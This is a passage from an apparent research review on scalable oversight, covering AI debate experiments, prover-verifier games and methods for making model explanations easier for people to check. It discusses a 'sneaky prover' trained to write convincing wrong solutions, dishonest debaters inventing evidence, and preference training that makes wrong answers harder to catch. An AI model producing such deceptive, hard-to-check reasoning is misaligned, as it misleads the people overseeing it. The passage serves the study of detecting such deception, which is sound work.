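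The gain is about as large as one would expect from comparing two arguments. If raters accepted 40% of the wrong options that advisers defended and were right 74% of the time overall, they must have accepted about 88% of the right ones, which gives a d′ of 1.43. Multiplying this by 1.41, as in the formula above, predicts an accuracy of 84% with two sides, which matches the accuracy in the debates. This calculation is rough, but it means the result can be explained without any special effect from rebuttals.

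One weakness of the experiment is that the researchers didn't randomly assign sessions to the two formats from the start. They introduced the single adviser four months after the debates began, and the mix of participants changed over that time. They ran partial checks for this.

When GPT-4 replaced people as debater or adviser, debate no longer had an advantage. Raters were 78% accurate with debates and 80% accurate with a single adviser. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much evidence as people did and often repeated itself. It was also bad at misleading raters, who were more accurate when it defended the wrong option (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%).

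*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) got better results with model-written arguments. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers used the one that a model acting as a reader rated most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, and each transcript was limited to 900 words, whether from two debaters or one adviser. Human raters were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with only the question and the two options. People who can read the whole story get at least 89% of such questions right.

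Khan and colleagues also used language models as raters. These raters became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but more persuasive single advisers, whom nobody opposed, made them less accurate.

### Why the results differ

| Who argued | Evidence available to raters | Comparison condition | Accuracy in comparison | Accuracy with two sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance writers, with counter-arguments (Parrish) | Story and quotations | Same evidence, no arguments | 74.8% | 72.2% |
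| GPT-3.5 (Recchia) | Conversation with the model | Conversation only | 69% | 73% |
| Skilled human debaters (Michael) | Verified quotations | Single adviser | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael) | Verified quotations | Single adviser | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan) | Verified quotations | Single adviser | 78% | 88% |

The comparison conditions explain much of the disagreement. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help people who already have the quotations, and found that they don't. Michael and Khan asked whether two advocates are better than one who is wrong half the time. Raters with a single adviser see only the evidence that adviser quotes, so a second adviser adds evidence as well as an argument. Real models are usually right more than half the time, so copying their answers is a much stronger alternative. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human raters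 did better with arguments on both sides than with a leading model that chose its own answer to defend.

Michael and colleagues attribute their success partly to hiding the story from raters. Raters must then depend on the arguments, which they may largely ignore when they can skim the story. Hiding the story also leaves much more room for improvement, since Khan's raters scored only 60% without help.

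Verified quotations were probably essential. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the rater could not find out. In a test with model raters, accuracy was lowest with arguments alone, higher with arguments and quotations, and highest with quotations alone. Parrish's human raters also did best with quotations alone. Much of the benefit of debate may therefore come from having two opponents choose the evidence. Neither Michael nor Khan tested this with human raters.

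The number of rounds seems to matter less. Parrish's counter-arguments made no difference, and Khan's model raters did best after only one or two rounds, although Michael and colleagues thought that debaters would lie less if they always had to expect another reply. Khan's human raters were also no more accurate when they could ask the debaters questions.

The skill of the debaters matters more. Debate had no advantage when the debaters were GPT-4 with ordinary prompts, but it did when they were skilled people or a heavily optimised GPT-4 Turbo. But Parrish's writers were also competent, so good arguments aren't enough when raters already have most of the evidence.

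Raters in the hidden-story debates had no prior opinion about the fictional events, so those experiments couldn't show whether debate overcomes confirmation bias. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested this by having people with different beliefs about COVID-19 judge claims about the disease. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with a single adviser. The adviser tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.

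## Attempts to make model explanations easier to check

Debate adds an opponent but leaves the original explanation unchanged. Other researchers have tried to improve the explanation itself, so that readers can see where it goes wrong. Some have trained models to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow. Others have rewritten the text afterwards or changed how it appears on screen.

### Training a model against a small checker

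In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI first trained a model on grade-school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. The model got more problems right, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate than they had been with the model's solutions from before this training.

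The researchers' remedy was a game between two models. The large one, called the prover, writes solutions in two roles. In its helpful role it should write correct solutions, and in its sneaky role it should write wrong ones that look correct. The small one, called the verifier, gives each solution a score. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The verifier learns from a mixture of right and wrong solutions to score the right ones higher.
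2. The prover practises both roles against this verifier. A convincing correct solution earns a reward in the helpful role and a penalty in the sneaky role, and a convincing wrong solution does the reverse. Any solution that scores below average earns a fixed penalty.
3. The prover's new solutions, including its latest tricks, go into the mixture for the next round.

With ideal players, the game settles only when the helpful prover is always right, the verifier always accepts its solutions, and no wrong solution can fool the verifier. Real models only approximate this, but the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool each new verifier. The game worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to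 fool.

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions written for a small model also suit people. They collected 15,983 judgments from 75 contractors, who saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. The contractors became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the untrained model's, and the trained prover solved many more problems than the untrained model. The game therefore kept solutions from becoming harder to check, as they do under ordinary training, but it did not make them easier to check than they had been at the start.

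These contractors judged only honest mistakes. The evidence on deliberate mistakes comes from an earlier pilot with ten people. Their accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell over the rounds as the errors became subtler. The researchers call the pilot potentially flawed, because people saw the rounds in order over a month and may have improved with practice or grown tired. If the decline is real, the same training that makes honest solutions easier to check also produces a model better at deceiving people.

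The game also lowered the prover's accuracy, a drop the researchers call a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the trained prover's accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. They tried to avoid this drop by dividing the work between two models. The solver learns only to get answers right, and the translator rewrites the solver's solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time, the translator's versions 56.9%, and a prover trained in the ordinary game 22.3%. But the ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee say may have been another main cause of its low score.

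They noticed that the translations became shorter and more structured, but did not test them on people. A translator has to argue for whatever answer it receives, so it could make wrong answers sound as convincing as right ones. The training is meant to prevent this by penalising convincing translations of wrong solutions, but only a test on people could show whether it does.

Researchers also use "legible" in different senses. Kirchner and colleagues call an output legible if a reader can understand it well enough to spot any error. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) counts reasoning as legible if a person can follow it, even when it is confused or mistaken. An easy-to-follow argument for a wrong answer could therefore get full marks under this rubric and still mislead readers.

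### A score for how well explanations expose errors

Zhu and colleagues proposed a score, v_bal, to compare explanations from any model. They sort answers into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether a rater judged it correctly from the answer alone. For each group, they calculate the share of verdicts that are correct when the rater also has the explanation. The score is the average of the four shares.

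Suppose a model gives 200 answers, of which 160 are right:

| Answer | Verdict from the answer alone | Number of answers | Correct verdicts with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accept | 120 | 114 (95%) |
| Right | Reject | 40 | 30 (75%) |
| Wrong | Reject | 24 | 18 (75%) |
| Wrong | Accept | 16 | 4 (25%) |

v_bal = ¼ × (95% + 75% + 75% + 25%) = 67.5%

In this invented case, explanations raise the rater's accuracy from 72% (144 of 200) to 83% (166 of 200), even though she rejects fewer wrong answers (22 instead of 24). Her v_bal is lower, at 67.5%, because the wrong answers count for half of it. A rater who accepts every answer scores 50%, as does one who ignores the explanations and repeats her earlier verdicts, since she gets 100% in two cells and 0% in the others.

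Unlike balanced accuracy, which is 72.5% here, v_bal also gives the answers that a rater misjudged on her own as much weight as those she judged correctly. This makes the score sensitive to small cells. The 16 answers in the last row count as much as the 120 in the first, so catching four more of those 16 errors would raise v_bal by more than six points.

### Model raters in place of people

Computing v_bal for many models takes a very large number of verdicts, so Zhu and colleagues used the language models GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as raters. They compared these models' verdicts with those of the 19 undergraduates who judged competition mathematics, using 40 answers, half of them correct. The students had up to four minutes per answer, without scratch paper or a calculator, and were paid more for accurate judgments.

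The next table compares the students with the model raters. The models gave some verdicts immediately and others after brief written reasoning. The last row is calculated from the accuracies.

| | Answer only | Answer only, with reasoning | Explanation | Explanation, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model raters' accuracy | 55.0% | 85.0% | 84.8% | 90.8% |
| Students' accuracy | 83.6% | – | 80.9% | – |
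| Kappa between models and students | 0.065 | 0.481 | 0.501 | 0.488 |
| Kappa expected if their errors were unrelated | 0.067 | 0.470 | 0.430 | 0.504 |

For the two columns with reasoning, the kappas compare the models with students who saw the same material.

Explanations helped the models much more than the students, partly because of how the researchers chose the items. Another reason is that a model that must say yes or no at once can't work through a competition problem, so the explanation supplies the reasoning, which the students could already do in their heads. When the models could reason for themselves, they reached 85.0% without any explanation.

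Kappa was near zero when models judged bare answers at once and about 0.5 when they had an explanation. Zhu and colleagues take the higher figure as support for using models in place of people. But two raters who are usually right will usually agree, even if their mistakes have nothing in common. If students are right with probability p and models with probability q, their errors are unrelated, and each accepts half of the answers, then

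kappa = (2p − 1) × (2q − 1)

For verdicts with explanations, this gives 0.618 × 0.696 = 0.43, not far below the observed 0.501. With only 40 items, the difference could be due to chance. The agreement therefore supports the claim that these models judge such problems about as accurately as the students did. It doesn't show that the same explanations mislead both the models and the students, which would need to be true for the models to stand in for human raters.

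For their main experiments, the researchers took answer-only verdicts from models that could reason and verdicts with explanations from models that couldn't, because these settings came closest to the students. Because the two sets of raters worked differently, a v_bal above 50% doesn't by itself prove that the explanation helped. The human study also covered only mathematics, while the later experiments included factual questions. All the v_bal results below come from model raters.

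### Do better models write more checkable explanations?

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on examples of good answers and then on people's preferences between answers. Zhu and colleagues followed two small open models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, through these stages. The table shows Tulu's results on GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems. The last two columns are averages over the two cells for each kind of answer.

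| Stage | Tulu's accuracy | v_bal | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 32.4% | 73.7% | 80.0% | 67.5% |
| After example answers | 65.9% | 85.4% | 79.5% | 91.4% |
| After preference training | 82.2% | 82.3% | 71.3% | 93.3% |
| Released model | 88.2% | 83.9% | 74.3% | 93.6% |

The researchers conclude that further training greatly improves accuracy but changes v_bal little. Their full results are more encouraging, with v_bal rising by 5 to 13 points from the first stage to the last in all eight combinations of model and question set. The improvement came almost entirely from right answers, where correct verdicts rose by 14 to 27 points. On wrong answers, the change in correct verdicts ranged from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 3.

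Preference training had the most worrying effect. In all eight combinations, raters rejected fewer wrong answers after this training (by 2 to 8 points) and accepted more right ones. They became more lenient, as people often do when they see an explanation. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes every answer more fluent and so removes signs that some are wrong.

They also compared seven models on five sets of questions, and the more accurate models tended to have lower v_bal. DeepSeek-V3 was right 95.9% of the time on GSM8K but had a v_bal of only 56.9%. Its explanations led raters to accept about three-quarters of the wrong answers that they had rejected when they saw only the answer. There were exceptions, such as Llama 4 Maverick, which was right on 90.3% of competition problems and had the highest v_bal of the seven (83.3%).

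This trend could appear even if stronger models' explanations were no more misleading. A strong model fails mostly on hard questions, where a small model rater would struggle to find the mistake whoever wrote the explanation. A weaker model also fails on easy questions, where mistakes are easier to see. Sorting answers by the answer-only verdict corrects for some of this difference, but probably not all. A fairer test would use only questions that both models get wrong.

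Very accurate models also give few wrong answers to measure. DeepSeek-V3 made about eight mistakes per 200 questions on GSM8K, and these determine half of its score. The released Tulu model made more mistakes, but its v_bal on GSM8K still varied across three separate experiments in the paper (83.9%, 78.8% and 75.7%), so small differences between models mean little.

### Rewriting the explanation

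If models don't write checkable explanations, another model might improve them afterwards. Zhu and colleagues first tried changing only the style, with numbered steps, more formal prose or simpler wording. They then tried two methods that used information from outside the explanation. Tulu did the rewriting each time, and the final answer stayed the same.

Reflect-and-rephrase uses other attempts at the same question:

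1. Tulu receives the answer and its explanation, together with several alternative responses.
2. It analyses where they agree and differ, and which steps in the original look doubtful.
3. It rewrites the original explanation with the doubtful steps marked as uncertain, without mentioning the alternatives.

For example, if one attempt gets 381 for 17 × 23 and the others get 391, the analysis can trace the difference to the line that gives 17 × 3 as 41. The rewritten explanation would include a warning about that line. This method doesn't need an answer key, only more attempts, but it can't expose a mistake that appears in every attempt.

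Oracle-rephrase, the method for factual questions, uses a stronger model as a fact-checker:

1. Tulu lists the claims in the explanation.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marks each claim as correct, incorrect or not verifiable, and says why.
3. Tulu rewrites the explanation with a visible note beside every claim that did not pass.

The researchers tested the methods on explanations by Llama 3.1, Tulu and OLMo 2. The table shows the range of changes in v_bal, in percentage points. MATH500 contains competition mathematics, MMLU contains academic multiple-choice questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite popular misconceptions.

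| | MATH500 | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style only | −1.7 to +3.0 | −8.0 to −1.5 | 0.0 to +4.3 | −1.4 to +2.6 |
| Reflect-and-rephrase | +2.4 to +6.1 | +2.7 to +8.3 | 0.0 to +3.6 | −6.9 to +0.7 |
| Oracle-rephrase | – | – | +4.5 to +8.6 | +2.6 to +6.9 |

Reflect-and-rephrase helped with mathematics, where a disagreement between attempts often points to a faulty step. On factual questions, two attempts may contain different claims, and a small model cannot determine which is true.

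The paper attributes the gains in mathematics mainly to raters rejecting more wrong answers. This fits the results for Llama's explanations of competition problems, where raters rejected 11 points more of the wrong answers and accepted about 3 points fewer of the right ones. With OLMo's explanations, most of the gain on these problems came from raters accepting more right answers. Changes of style alone had raised OLMo's score on them by 2 to 3 points, so some of the benefit may have come from having Tulu as the writer.

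In oracle-rephrase, Claude saw the whole response and could presumably have answered many of the questions itself, so the notes partly pass on a stronger model's opinion of the answer. Telling raters whether Claude thought the answer was right might have helped them as much or more. Similarly, telling raters how many alternative attempts agreed with an answer might help as much as reflect-and-rephrase. The paper includes neither comparison, so the gains show that the outside information helps, but not whether putting it into an explanation adds anything.

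Adding doubt to explanations without adding new information did very little. The researchers had Tulu reword the explanations in which a model had the least confidence so that they expressed doubt, using three measures of confidence. If those measures had picked out the wrong answers, hedging only the low-confidence explanations should have worked best. In most cases, hedging all of them or none worked better, and the gain was usually below two points. Steyvers and colleagues had found that people were better at judging answers when the wording matched the model's internal probability. The two results may differ because people respond to hedging differently from model raters, or because the models' confidence was less informative in these experiments.

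### Changing how people read the steps

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) presented the same reasoning in four formats. They assigned undergraduates at two American universities to one format each and analysed results from 125 of them. One group read ordinary step-by-step text. A second read similar text one step at a time, with the important quantities highlighted. A third saw each step as a line of simplified computer code, and a fourth saw a diagram with quantities as boxes and calculations as the lines joining them. The last three formats were interactive, with buttons for moving through the steps. They also showed a summary of the problem beside the reasoning and gave each variable its own colour.

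Each student judged ten solutions to GSM8K problems, with no time limit. Nine of the solutions each contained a different type of labelled error, such as a missing step or a wrong unit conversion. Students who rejected a solution also had to say which step was wrong.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Wrong step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
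| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Students given each interactive format were significantly more accurate than those given ordinary text, both in their verdicts and in finding the wrong step. The interactive formats did not differ significantly in verdict accuracy, so the diagram's lead may be due to chance. It is also unclear from the experiment which feature helped, because all three formats added the summary, colours and buttons together.

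The differences in time are not convincing. Times within each group of roughly 30 students varied by about 40 seconds from the average, so a gap of seven seconds could easily be chance, and no two formats differed significantly in time. Zhou and colleagues also report the same overall test result, H(3) = 13.12, for verdicts, finding the wrong step and time. As with the repeated figure in the LSAT study, at least some of these must be copying mistakes.

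A student who rejected all ten solutions without reading them would have scored 90%, higher than any of the groups. With only one correct solution per student, the verdicts can't show whether an interface improved discrimination or just made students more suspicious. They do put limits on false acceptance, because

accuracy = 0.1 × H + 0.9 × (1 − F)

with H and F again the shares of right and wrong solutions accepted. Whatever the value of H, students accepted between 18% and 29% of the wrong solutions in ordinary text and between 5% and 16% in the diagram. The diagram therefore did reduce false acceptance. Finding the wrong step is better evidence that students understood the reasoning, because the solutions had four to seven steps and a guess would usually miss. Suspicion alone can't explain a rise from 66.1% to 85.2%.

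These students knew enough mathematics to solve the problems themselves, so the interfaces mainly saved them the effort of keeping track of numbers. This result is consistent with Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when they make checking easier. Colouring a formula would be less helpful to a reader who couldn't tell whether it was the right one.

The result also shows a risk in testing explanations only on model raters. Zhu and colleagues based their style changes partly on Zhou and colleagues' finding. One of these changes, putting the reasoning into numbered steps, lowered v_bal on GSM8K by 1.7 to 4.7 points with model raters. Tulu may have made some errors less visible when it rewrote the text, whereas Zhou's interfaces kept the labelled mistakes. But a model rater also doesn't lose its place in a long paragraph as a person does, so its ratings may not reflect an improvement that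 helps human readers.
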